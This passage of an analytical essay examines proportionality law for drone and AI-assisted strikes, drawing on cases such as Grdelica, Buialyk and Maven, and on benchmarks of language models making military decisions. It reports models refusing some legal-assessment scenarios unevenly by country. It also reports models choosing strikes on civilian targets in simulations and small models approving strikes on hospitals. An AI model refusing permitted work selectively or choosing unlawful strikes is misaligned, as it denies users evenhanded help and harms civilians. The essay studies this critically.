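Any of these designs could let the software stop a strike but never approve one. A person would first have to judge the strike proportionate, and the software would then check it against the limit, price or formula. If the software is too strict, the army loses some lawful attacks. If it is too lenient, a strike still can't go ahead unless a person has judged it proportionate. Jensen, who reads the law as requiring an analysis but not specifically a human judgment, would presumably find the restriction unnecessary.

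With a limit of 10 deaths, such a program would stop the morning strike even if a tired commander had approved it. It would not stop the night strike in a lull, so the commander would have to notice that the attack had no purpose. It might also block a lawful attack, because some reasonable commanders would accept more than 10 deaths if destroying the bridge would leave the enemy 9,000 tonnes short just before a decisive battle.

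The protection depends on people judging as carefully as they would without the software. Suppose that 20 out of 100 proposed strikes would be excessive, and that staff working alone reject 15 of those 20. Software that catches half of the other 5 would let 2 or 3 go ahead. But if the staff come to rely on the software and reject only 8, then 12 excessive strikes reach it and 6 go ahead, one more than with no software. This assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to the staff's. If both use the same old traffic count, the software may catch none of the excessive strikes that the staff miss.

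The display could help by showing nothing when the software does not reject an attack. If it showed a green light, commanders might treat the absence of a rejection as approval, much as the conference after the Mullah Omar case intended a number under the limit to settle the matter.

A refusal can also lead to civilian deaths. If the software stops a drone strike, the commander may use artillery that no such software controls, or tanks that the strike would have held at the river may cross it and shell a town.

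The army also has to decide who can overrule a refusal. If the operator can do it alone, the refusal is only a warning. If nobody can, commanders will probably resist the system, and the arrangement would go against American doctrine. Under the 2015 instruction, commanders were not to use the estimation method as the sole reason to impede or delay an attack on a lawful target. Arkin's governor required two people to authorise any change to its permanent constraints from the law of war. A similar rule for overriding a refusal would at least ensure that a second person had looked at the case, provided that this person did not approve every request as Austin approved Gersten's.

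## What happens between launch and strike

Even a strike that a second officer has reviewed can become unlawful while the weapon is on its way. Suppose a commander approves the night attack on the bridge at 2.00, expecting 2 deaths on the span, and the drone needs 40 minutes to get there. At 2.39 a bus with 40 passengers drives onto the bridge. The approval was reasonable when the commander gave it, but going ahead could now kill 42 people on the span.

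### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the strike if the target turns out to be civilian or specially protected, or if the expected harm turns out to be excessive. The ICRC treats this as a duty to do everything feasible. It holds that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own.

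Suspending an attack on a supply bridge usually sacrifices little military advantage. If the bridge carries 300 tonnes of military supplies a day, waiting ten minutes for the bus to cross lets about two more tonnes through, which could not plausibly justify 40 more deaths. Waiting is riskier when the target moves, because ten minutes later a train may be in a tunnel or at a platform full of people.

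The difficulty at a bridge is noticing traffic in time. Every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can divert it. If that point comes ten seconds before impact, a bus at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in that time, and a train at 120 covers about 330. So someone has to watch the road or track on both sides as well as the bridge, and work out whether any approaching vehicle has civilians on board. The person aiming the weapon is badly placed to do this, because aiming means concentrating on one spot.

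### The train on the Grdelica bridge

NATO's attack on the railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge went wrong in this way, and the prosecutor's committee at the ICTY later reconstructed it. At about 11.40 on 12 April 1999, an aircraft launched a guided bomb from many miles away. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the pilot was staring at the aim point on a five-inch screen when a passenger train moved into view, less than a second before impact. By Clark's account, the pilot could no longer divert the bomb. It cut the second of the train's five carriages in half.

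The bridge was still standing, so the pilot circled back and aimed a second bomb at the end opposite the one the train had come from. But the train had slid forward, smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the second bomb hit the train as well. The committee reported at least ten dead and 15 injured. The Serbian Ministry of Defence, in *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica*, counts 15 identified dead and assumes that more than 50 people died.

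A German, Ekkehard Wenz, sent the prosecutor a technical report arguing that events had moved more slowly than NATO's video suggested, which would have given the crew more time. He also believed that the crew had aimed at the train. The committee rejected that second claim because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout. It thought that even on Wenz's timing, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

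The committee recommended against an investigation, even though its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb.

It is hard to blame someone who had a second, or even seven, to recognise a train and act. It is easier to fault the planners, who could presumably have found out when a numbered international train was due, although trains in wartime often run late.

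The second bomb is much harder to defend. By then the crew knew that a train was on or near the bridge, and the bridge could not move. Clark said the pilot believed the mission still had to be accomplished, but gave no reason why it could not wait until the smoke cleared. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) concluded that NATO had failed to suspend the attack after it was evident that the bomb had struck civilians. That seems right, and the committee's decision doesn't contradict it. The committee was deciding whether to open a criminal investigation, and recklessness is a higher bar than failing to take a feasible precaution. The reported second strike on the B1 bridge raises the same question.

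Two days after Grdelica, NATO did suspend an attack. Its aircraft had been bombing what the crews took for Serbian military convoys near Djakovica in Kosovo. The bombing killed some 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. At about 12.40 somebody questioned the target because Serbian convoys were not usually that large. The order to stop until the target was verified went out at around 13.00, which was quick for a chain of command but very slow for the people on the road. The ICTY committee counted the suspension in NATO's favour. Still, the first bomb had fallen at about 11.10, and one aircraft was dropping more at around the time the doubt was raised.

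Software could have helped at Grdelica. An image classifier can easily recognise a train on a railway line, and a program that monitored the whole approach would not have missed it by focusing on the crosshairs. Software that can only abort a strike might have diverted the first bomb if the train came into view early enough.

The crew already knew the important fact before the second bomb, so better detection would have helped little. A fixed instruction never to strike while a train is on the bridge would have helped more, provided that the program also held off when smoke filled its view. Holding off by default makes sense for any fixed supply bridge, because the few tonnes of supplies that might cross during a needless delay matter less than the lives lost in a wrong strike.

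### When an attack begins

At Grdelica, a person was watching when the train appeared. After the launch of an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody watching, and lawyers disagree about when such an attack starts and who has to assess it.

The ICRC proposes that each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes an object, that counts as a separate attack, which began when a person activated the weapon. It reasons that humans must make the assessments the law requires, and no human chooses targets after activation. It also cites treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

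The user therefore has to assess every possible strike in advance, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. For a drone patrolling a river, the user has to know, for each bridge at each hour, whether it would be a military objective, who would be on it, and what military advantage destroying it would bring.

One rival view is that an attack begins only when the weapon's sensors find a match and the strike starts. This is closer to ordinary speech, since a drone that patrols all night and finds nothing has not attacked anyone. It would also tie the proportionality assessment to the latest facts. But no person is making decisions at that moment, so either the software makes the assessment or nobody does. The commander would still have some obligations under this view, because Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack, and sending out the drone is planning. However, the view would weaken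 the argument that a human must have considered each strike beforehand.

The whole operation, from activation to the last strike, might also count as a single attack. Suppose a patrol destroys three bridges. Two of the strikes kill nobody and halt an armoured division's supplies, while the third kills 15 people and achieves nothing. The 15 deaths might look acceptable for the total gain if the strikes are judged as one attack, but the third strike is unlawful on its own if the commander could have expected that result. The ICRC would combine the advantages only if the strikes were part of one limited attack.

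The dispute also affects how an attacker may use averages. Suppose the drone waits near the invented bridge for three hours at night and strikes when a military column appears. An hourly bus with 40 people on board spends one minute on the bridge. A strike at a random moment has a 1 in 60 chance of catching it:

40 deaths × 1/60 = about 0.7 expected deaths

That raises the expected total from 8 to 8.7, still below a casualty limit of 10. But a strike that hit while the bus was on the span would kill 48 people, 42 on the span and 6 among the ambulance patients. If the user has to be satisfied about every possible strike, an average below the limit is not enough. The user would have to fit the drone's waiting time between buses, or have the drone hold off whenever a bus is near.

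Taken literally, the requirement would rule out many ordinary weapons too, since no pilot can be certain that a train won't appear while a bomb is in the air. It is more workable because it is limited to reasonably foreseeable changes. An hourly bus is foreseeable, but an aid convoy that has taken a wrong turn probably isn't.

The Protocol's word "expected" gives some support to averaging. Both approaches should lead to the same conclusion in this example, though, because the duty to take feasible precautions already requires the attacker to avoid the bus if that is easy. They lead to different conclusions when avoiding the rare disaster would mean giving up a significant military advantage, as with a column that will cross only once.

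### Changes that a drone cannot see

A bus would be visible from the drone, but most of the other changes that could make the strike on the invented bridge unlawful would not be.

| Change after launch | Effect on the assessment | Can the drone's camera detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bus drives onto the bridge | More deaths on the span | Yes, if the camera covers the approaches |
| The enemy opens a floating bridge upstream | Much smaller military advantage | Only if the drone passes over it |
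| A landslide closes the ambulances' detour | More deaths among patients | No |
| Headquarters postpones the offensive | Little or no military advantage | No |
| The two governments agree a ceasefire | Little or no military advantage | No |

Software on the drone is well suited to the first of these because it reacts faster than a person, who can also get bored after a few hours. News of the others goes to headquarters, and it helps only if headquarters can still contact the drone.

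The ICRC therefore holds that an autonomous weapon should let its user monitor the situation and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off when it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. Self-destruction and the backup keep a drone from striking a day late, but they do not stop it from striking when a ceasefire takes effect ten minutes before it arrives.

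In the ICRC's view, an army also cannot excuse itself by pointing to the weapon it chose. The rules on precautions may require an attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, if using one is feasible. Commanders will often answer, sometimes correctly, that jamming would have stopped any drone that needed a pilot. If the target is a fixed bridge, they would also have to explain why they could not wait for a better moment or use a missile with a short flight time, which leaves less time for the facts to change.

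*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only what people put into it before launch remains relevant for liability. It may be impossible to establish afterwards what the drone detected. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably after the link is cut is unlikely to face prosecution.

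This point is strong when applied to criminal trials, but weaker as a claim that existing law does not cover the problem. Launching a drone that nobody can recall toward a place where civilians foreseeably gather may itself breach the duty to take precautions, whatever the drone does next. But courts seldom hold states to that duty, and the argument for a new treaty rests largely on this lack of enforcement.

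### Russian drones and Ukrainian trains

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's railways, in which drones search for moving trains, is the closest current case to an autonomous weapon hunting for transport. Most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials. Euromaidan Press' *Russia drove most ships from Ukraine's ports* (2026) gives 1,200 attacks on railway infrastructure in 2025 and 1,534 in 2026 up to 24 August, a rise from about three a day to more than six. The number of damaged locomotives has risen faster.

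| Period | Locomotives hit |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 9 |
| July to December 2025 | 119 |
| January to March 2026 | 81 |
| Six months to mid-August 2026 | More than 250 |

The last two periods overlap. By 24 August 2026 the total had reached 492. Damaged track often reopens within hours, but locomotives are hard to replace, and by April Ukraine had permanently lost about 50.

Oleksandr Pertsovskyi, who runs the state railway, says Russia wants to cut the export routes from Ukraine's industrial regions to Odesa's ports and the western border. The Ukrainian military expert Pavlo Narozhnyi gives a second aim in *Russia steps up drone attacks on Ukraine's railways* (Rzheutska, 2026). He says most military equipment travels by rail, so losing locomotives makes it harder to get forces to the front. The difference matters in law because a locomotive pulling tanks is a military objective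 by use, while one pulling grain for export qualifies, if at all, only on the American war-sustaining view or if there is real evidence that the army will use it next.

Narozhnyi says Russian operators watch a line, wait for a train and aim at the engine. He doubts that they are selective. "They'll attack any train," he said. In March 2026 a drone hit a train carrying 200 passengers from Kyiv to Sumy, damaging the locomotive but injuring nobody.

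### What the Geran-4 Seeker leaves to its operator

One of the drones in this campaign, the Geran-4 Seeker, sends video to an operator who searches for targets, according to Euromaidan Press. When the operator selects one, onboard software guides the final approach. On 19 July 2026 Russia's defence ministry acknowledged that a Seeker had struck a locomotive the day before near Volniansk, in the Zaporizhzhia region, and said the locomotive was hauling Ukrainian military equipment. It is not publicly known how many other locomotives Seekers have hit, because operators can also fly ordinary drones into moving trains by hand.

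This is terminal guidance, which does not by itself make the Seeker an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Set against the five parts of the judgment, the division of work looks roughly like this:

| Part of the judgment | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Classifying the train | The operator, with any intelligence about its cargo |
| Estimating civilian harm | The operator, who can see passenger carriages and stations |
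| Estimating military advantage | The commanders who ordered attacks on locomotives |
| Comparing the two | The operator or a commander |
| Keeping the result current | The operator, until the software takes over |

So a person can make every part of the assessment, except possibly in the last few moments. Euromaidan Press describes no way for the operator to call off the final approach. If there is none, the operator is in much the same position as the pilot at Grdelica after the bomb had locked on, and would be expected under the law to look carefully at the train and the track ahead before selecting the train as a target.

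The table shows who can make each judgment, but not whether anyone does. If Narozhnyi is right that the operators shoot at whatever train they find, they are deciding to strike without assessing proportionality. Having a human operator does not guarantee a lawful attack, though critics of autonomous weapons sometimes write as if it did.

### The strike at Buialyk

On 13 August 2026 a jet-powered Shahed-type drone hit the locomotive of the Odesa–Dnipro passenger train at Buialyk station in the Odesa region, killing the driver, Ivan Shevchyk, and his assistant, Vasyl Morozov. A monitoring team had spotted the drone and ordered the train to stop, and it was pulling into the station so that its 340 passengers, 67 of them children, could get off. All the passengers escaped unhurt. Pertsovskyi wrote that a sharp manoeuvre by a jet drone takes minutes and that the crew did not have time to stop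 completely and save themselves. Ukrainian prosecutors have opened a war crimes case.

Euromaidan Press does not identify the drone as a Seeker, and the legal judgment depends on how it was guided. If an operator was watching live video, they could probably see that this was a passenger train and chose to hit it anyway. Whether the attack was lawful would then depend little on the two deaths, because the operator had to expect harm to some of the 340 people behind the engine. It is also doubtful that the locomotive was a military objective while it was pulling holidaymakers and children. If someone instead sent the drone to the station's coordinates, the question would be what that person knew about the timetable.

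Trains complicate the assessment in a way that bridges don't, because their surroundings change as they move. A train carries most of its civilians with it, so an operator who has identified a passenger train at one point on the line knows roughly how many people will be aboard ten kilometres further on. But while a hit on the engine in open country may endanger the crew and the front carriage, a hit at a station also endangers everyone on the platform.

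Ukraine's safety measures also change the estimate of civilian harm. Railway staff watch the airspace with the armed forces, and they stop trains and evacuate passengers when a drone approaches. An evacuation can put several hundred people beside the target for a few minutes. An operator who estimated the harm while the train was moving would have to estimate it again once the train stopped. Two days after the strike at Buialyk, the railway increased the distance at which it halts and evacuates a train, which gives passengers more time to get clear.

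The defences also affect who makes the decision. Ukraine has fitted trains with jammers, and on 13 and 14 August its forces struck two relay stations that carried signals between Russian operators and their drones. These measures have protected many trains, but they work by cutting the drone off from its operator, the one person who could notice the children on the platform and turn away. They also give Russia a reason to build drones that need no operator. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) quotes an interview with the Ukrainian outlet DOU in which Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on technology, called it "a question of time" before Shaheds use AI to identify targets.

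### Reported cases of drones choosing for themselves

Until recently, drones in this war mostly used machine vision to home in on targets that a person had picked. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an earlier assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, found that these drones could not yet tell targets apart on their own. Reports from 2026 describe greater autonomy.

The foreword to the Norwegian Refugee Council's study by McAvoy and colleagues mentions "at least one case" in which a drone with onboard AI apparently selected a target without human oversight. The foreword does not identify the case. The best documented candidate is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

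*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once there, it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, because its developers had trained it to recognise them. It never reached the tanks. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) adds that it failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded close by. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from an AI-controlled Russian drone.

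Ukrainian investigators inferred that the drone was autonomous mainly because drones of this kind had no radio link to an operator and carried software listing the kinds of object to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the original New York Times article, though officials showed reporters two others. There is good evidence that Russia was using such drones in the city but somewhat weaker evidence that this drone was one of them, and all of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side.

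Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the tanks, but the operators also selected a place. Before launch, they could have asked whether that gas station was a military objective and how many people would be near it. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as gas station pumps. If they are right, the most serious error was the human decision to target the gas station.

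This was probably still an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, since a general description of an object triggered the strike. The software could choose only among the objects at one site. A failure to steer seems to have killed these three people. An estimate of civilian harm around the tanks would have left the victims out unless it also allowed for the drone crashing on the way. Without a link to the drone, nobody could have called off the attack when people came into view.

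Gwara Media reports that Russia also used AI-driven V2U drones against gas stations in Kharkiv in May.

The clearest public claim that a drone picked out a vehicle concerns a Ukrainian test in 2024, in which the drones had a wider choice of targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a drone company, said in June 2026 that ten drones had flown to an area near Bakhmut and attacked what they found there without human control. *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test* (Particle.news, 2026) reports that later reconnaissance found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the claim comes from the maker and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a human.

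If the area held only soldiers, the test raised no real question of proportionality, because there was no civilian harm to weigh. Giving the same instruction for a road that civilians use would be indefensible.

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target using a map that people had drawn. If such a map marks where a drone may strike, the people who draw it can set tighter limits by leaving out bridges and stations.

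None of these reports describes a drone that chose a train on its own.

### Ukrainian drones on the roads to Crimea

Ukraine is running its own campaign against supply routes, mostly with drones flown by people. For *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) visited crews of the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment, who launch heavy drones from southern Ukraine. Operators then fly the drones over a satellite connection from a control room that can be anywhere in the country. The campaign is meant to stop Russia from supplying its forces in occupied Crimea and bringing in fuel, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026). Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, says in PBS's *Ukraine’s drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* that the aim is to keep the peninsula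 from serving as a staging ground.

Ukraine has also tested greater drone autonomy in Crimea. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said that a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection to a pilot had carried out test strikes there but was not in mass production. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from these tests. The kinds of target the drones were instructed to look for are not public.

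That detail would matter a lot on a highway, where a tanker may be taking fuel to an armoured brigade or to a petrol station in Simferopol. An operator can follow the tanker for twenty minutes to see whether it turns off at a barracks. A drone that recognises tankers but has lost its link to the operator can only strike the tanker or leave it alone.

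## Evidence on how people and models judge

People who oppose letting software judge proportionality often assume that experienced officers do it reasonably well. Researchers have tested this by asking officers and scholars to judge the same attacks, and more recently they have tested language models too. They have much less evidence about people who approve what software proposes, although American forces relied heavily on that arrangement in Iran.

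### Officers and scholars on the same attacks

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiment on people. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

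The academics and officers responded to the facts that should matter, but their answers did not converge. A group can pass one of these tests of reliability and fail the other. Suppose one officer would accept 2 deaths at the invented bridge for a shortfall of 750 tonnes and 6 for a shortfall of 9,000, while another would accept 20 and 60. Both would accept three times as many deaths for the larger shortfall, but the second would accept ten times as many as the first in each attack.

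The level of agreement among Americans differed greatly from the level among non-Americans, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would help it find the coefficient that converts a target's military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't".

Other experiments fit this pattern. The 331 lawyers and legal academics in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, who judged targeted killings of suspected terrorists, also responded to relevant facts. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes six studies with thousands of participants in Israel and the United States. In most, people read about a country planning to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area, and gave the largest number of unintended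 deaths they would find morally acceptable. Conservatives accepted more deaths than liberals did. The researchers separately asked how many deaths participants thought were unavoidable, so the gap is unlikely to come only from different beliefs about the military facts.

This evidence weakens one argument for keeping people in charge. If an officer's nationality and politics affect proportionality judgments, a town's chance of losing its bridge depends partly on who is on duty. Software could remove that variation, but it could do so by applying the most permissive officer's limit every time.

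The disagreement does not show whether a machine would judge better than the officers, because nobody has a correct figure to compare them with. It also makes the machine harder to test, because almost every answer will pass a test that accepts any answer some expert would give.

A written scenario also leaves out much of how a headquarters works. A commander can ask for newer images, hear a lawyer's objection and change the plan. Discussion might bring officers' judgments closer together across headquarters, or only within each one. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concluded from the results that the law should focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and on how it investigates afterwards.

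*In Bello Proportionality*, by three of the same researchers, goes further and argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act, rather than looking for a formula. That would give a programmer even less to copy, though a commander who took this approach could still use software for factual tasks such as counting trucks.

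### Ninety simulated crises

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what language models do when they command a country's forces. In each simulation, one model played six countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included five strikes each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Another model summarised the results after each turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten in each of three regions.

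| Model | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with any such strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 17.43 | 3.47 | About two thirds |
| GPT-4o | 16.83 | 1.50 | About one third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 14.77 | 0.90 | About one sixth |

The models' differences in dual-use strikes were not statistically significant. The models differed more in their strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and no proportionality assessment could justify those strikes.

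Drinkall had no human group for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 15 or 17 dual-use strikes is a lot. Six countries each took three actions in each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. Dual-use strikes made up a sixth of the menu, so choosing at random would have produced about 42, and the models chose less than half as many. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half of its options were attacks.

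The dual-use strike rate measures which targets a model chooses, and a dual-use target such as a bridge can be lawful. Two models could each strike 17 dual-use objects, one after weighing the harm from each strike and the other without considering civilians at all. Drinkall collected the models' stated reasons but left analysis of them to later research.

The casualty figures do not show how well a model weighs harm against advantage either. Drinkall gave every type of dual-use and civilian target a fixed number of expected deaths, including 5 for a bridge on a supply route, 19 for a port and 30 for a railway station. Each number is the average from three past attacks in a conflict database. Drinkall points out that the numbers do not vary with the time of day, warnings or how many people live nearby. At the invented bridge, planners expect 2 deaths on the span at night and 15 in the morning,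 but the scoring would count 5 at either hour, so a model would not improve its score by waiting until dark. The scoring gives no value to military advantage, so nobody could use the scores to judge whether a strike was excessive.

The average casualty value of the models' dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which is worrying for any army that wants a model to revise its plans over several days. Each type of target has a fixed casualty value, so the rise can only come from a change in which types the models chose, and a few strikes on the types with the highest values could produce much of it. For example, adding one strike on a residential area, which counts as 221 deaths, to 19 strikes that average 15 would raise the mean to about 25.

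The region sometimes mattered too, although the scenario was otherwise the same. Gemini-2.5 struck dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. This could be bias, but the model might also have selected fewer bridges and railways because the South China Sea crisis was at sea.

All three models are now well out of date, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to what a headquarters would get from current software.

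### What newer tests measure

Models can answer questions about the law correctly without following it. *ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military rules, and GPT-4o shared the top score of 95.4 per cent. The same model family chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a high score on the rules is weak evidence of what a model will do when its task is to win a war.

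In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models for a course of action. This study is closer to the problem because some scenarios involve dual-use infrastructure or a proportionality calculation. Three military law experts wrote checklists for the legal principles, and three language models used the checklists to grade the answers.

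| Model | Legally compliant decisions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small enough for a laptop) | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small enough for a laptop) | 31.0% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent. The large models tended to make subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several objectives. The small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning hospitals' legal protection. Models that named more of the legal constraints also broke fewer of them, which suggests that many violations came from overlooking a rule. A decision-support system could partly correct for this by giving the model the relevant rules every time.

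The gap between large and small models matters for drones because a drone that has lost its link can use only a model small enough to run on board. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to save memory, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Even the compressed small models usually took longer than the five seconds the test allowed for a tactical decision. Newer small models may do better, but a disconnected drone will probably still have to rely on a weaker model than a connected one could use.

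The proportionality scores warrant more caution than the others. A checklist can establish whether a model noticed a hospital, but Li and colleagues' proportionality checklist also covers the comparison of expected advantage with expected harm, based on "established case precedents". Few such precedents exist, so a high score may mainly reflect agreement with the three experts who wrote the checklist. De Wijze and colleagues found that such experts disagree with one another.

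Another weakness is that all three graders were also contestants, and they finished first, second and fourth. The checklists limited their discretion, but a fair comparison would use graders who were not contestants.

Some models also refused to assess certain scenarios, including GPT-5.4 Pro, which refused 18.4 per cent of them. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar. A military staff relying on such a model might therefore be able to get an assessment of a bridge in Ukraine but not of one over the Litani in Lebanon.

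In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat countries unevenly. With help from legal experts, they wrote 61 scenarios about violations of international law. They gave each scenario to seven open-weight models twice, swapping the names of the attacking and victim countries and changing nothing else. Another model then scored how differently the two answers treated the countries, on a scale from 0 to 15.

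Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about invented or uncontested ones. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. Much of the gap came from word choice and how the models assigned blame, and for some models much of it came from refusing to answer about only one of the two countries. But rewording the opening sentence also changed the answers substantially, so some of what looks like political bias in a single pair is inconsistency. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, and models that reason for longer might be more consistent.

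None of these tests examines a model's reasons for a proportionality verdict in much depth. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) does so for cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which asks whether a state's interference with someone's rights is proportionate. This rule differs from the one for attacks, but it also requires a balance, and the court publishes its reasoning. In a Turkish prison case, the court accepted a restriction partly because staff could not reasonably check large quantities of photocopies and printouts, a practical point the model missed.

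An officer who has moved an army across a river has similar practical knowledge, such as how often repair estimates are wrong. A model might lack this knowledge, which could make its verdict too strict or too permissive. The gap would be harder to detect than in the prison case, because no court has published a reference answer for the bridge.

No one appears to have published a test in which current models receive a full file on an attack, give a proportionality verdict with reasons, and have their answers compared with the decisions of a large group of officers and lawyers.

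### When a person approves the software's proposal

Armies often respond to concerns about such models by saying that a person makes the final decision. Dorsey observes that many people consider decision-support systems less of a problem than autonomous weapons because they presume a human will correct the errors. But a reviewer can correct only the errors they notice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it.

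In a well-known military example from March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and according to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their trust in the system was understandable because they thought the missile was coming at them. Planners attacking a supply bridge are rarely under such an immediate threat, so the same trust would be harder to justify.

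Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target. In that time, an officer could read "2 expected deaths" and confirm that the picture shows a bridge, but would need much longer to discover that the software had left out ambulance patients or used a month-old traffic count.

Time alone is a poor measure of how carefully someone has reviewed a target. A commander who has spent a day studying a bridge may need only ten seconds to confirm that nothing has changed, while another might look at the screen for half an hour and learn nothing because the software's assumptions are hidden. Dorsey notes that people are supposed to verify targets with additional intelligence sources, but this is hardly an independent check if the software has already drawn on those sources.

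The approval rate is not a much better measure of how well staff catch excessive strikes. Suppose staff review 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 20 would be excessive, and approve 990, or 99 per cent. If all 10 refusals are among the 20, the staff have stopped half of the excessive strikes. If they had refused 10 at random, the approval rate would be the same, but they would have stopped an average of only 0.2 excessive strikes.

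A reviewer who would approve a strike whatever the file contained is not judging it, even if their name is on the approval. An army can test for this by slipping in proposals with known faults, such as one to strike a bridge that no military vehicle has used for months, and checking whether reviewers approve them as readily as the rest.

### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

The largest recent use of such a system was in the American campaign against Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and that in March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November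 2026) that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

At a thousand targets a day, a single officer approving them all would have 86 seconds for each, too little to assess proportionality. But thirty teams working around the clock could give each target about 43 minutes, and planners can study fixed targets such as bridges long before a war. Many strikes may also have been on military sites with no civilians nearby. The pace is therefore a good reason to demand figures on how many people reviewed targets and how long they took, but without those figures it doesn't show whether proportionality was properly assessed.

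If the 13,500 strikes took place in the roughly 40 days before the April ceasefire, the average was about 340 a day. Reviewing targets at that rate for weeks is probably harder than doing so for one very busy day, because the list of prepared targets runs out and reviewers have to assess new ones while tired.

Critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) propose questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Legislators could start by asking about the time and staff available for each review.

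*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia to test supporters' claim that better information makes strikes safer. Civilian harm rose after the system arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had made targeting more accurate. This before-and-after comparison cannot establish that Maven caused the increase, since commanders may have changed their tactics or chosen different targets at the same time. Even so, the findings leave the burden of proof on those who say the software saved lives.

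### The school in Minab

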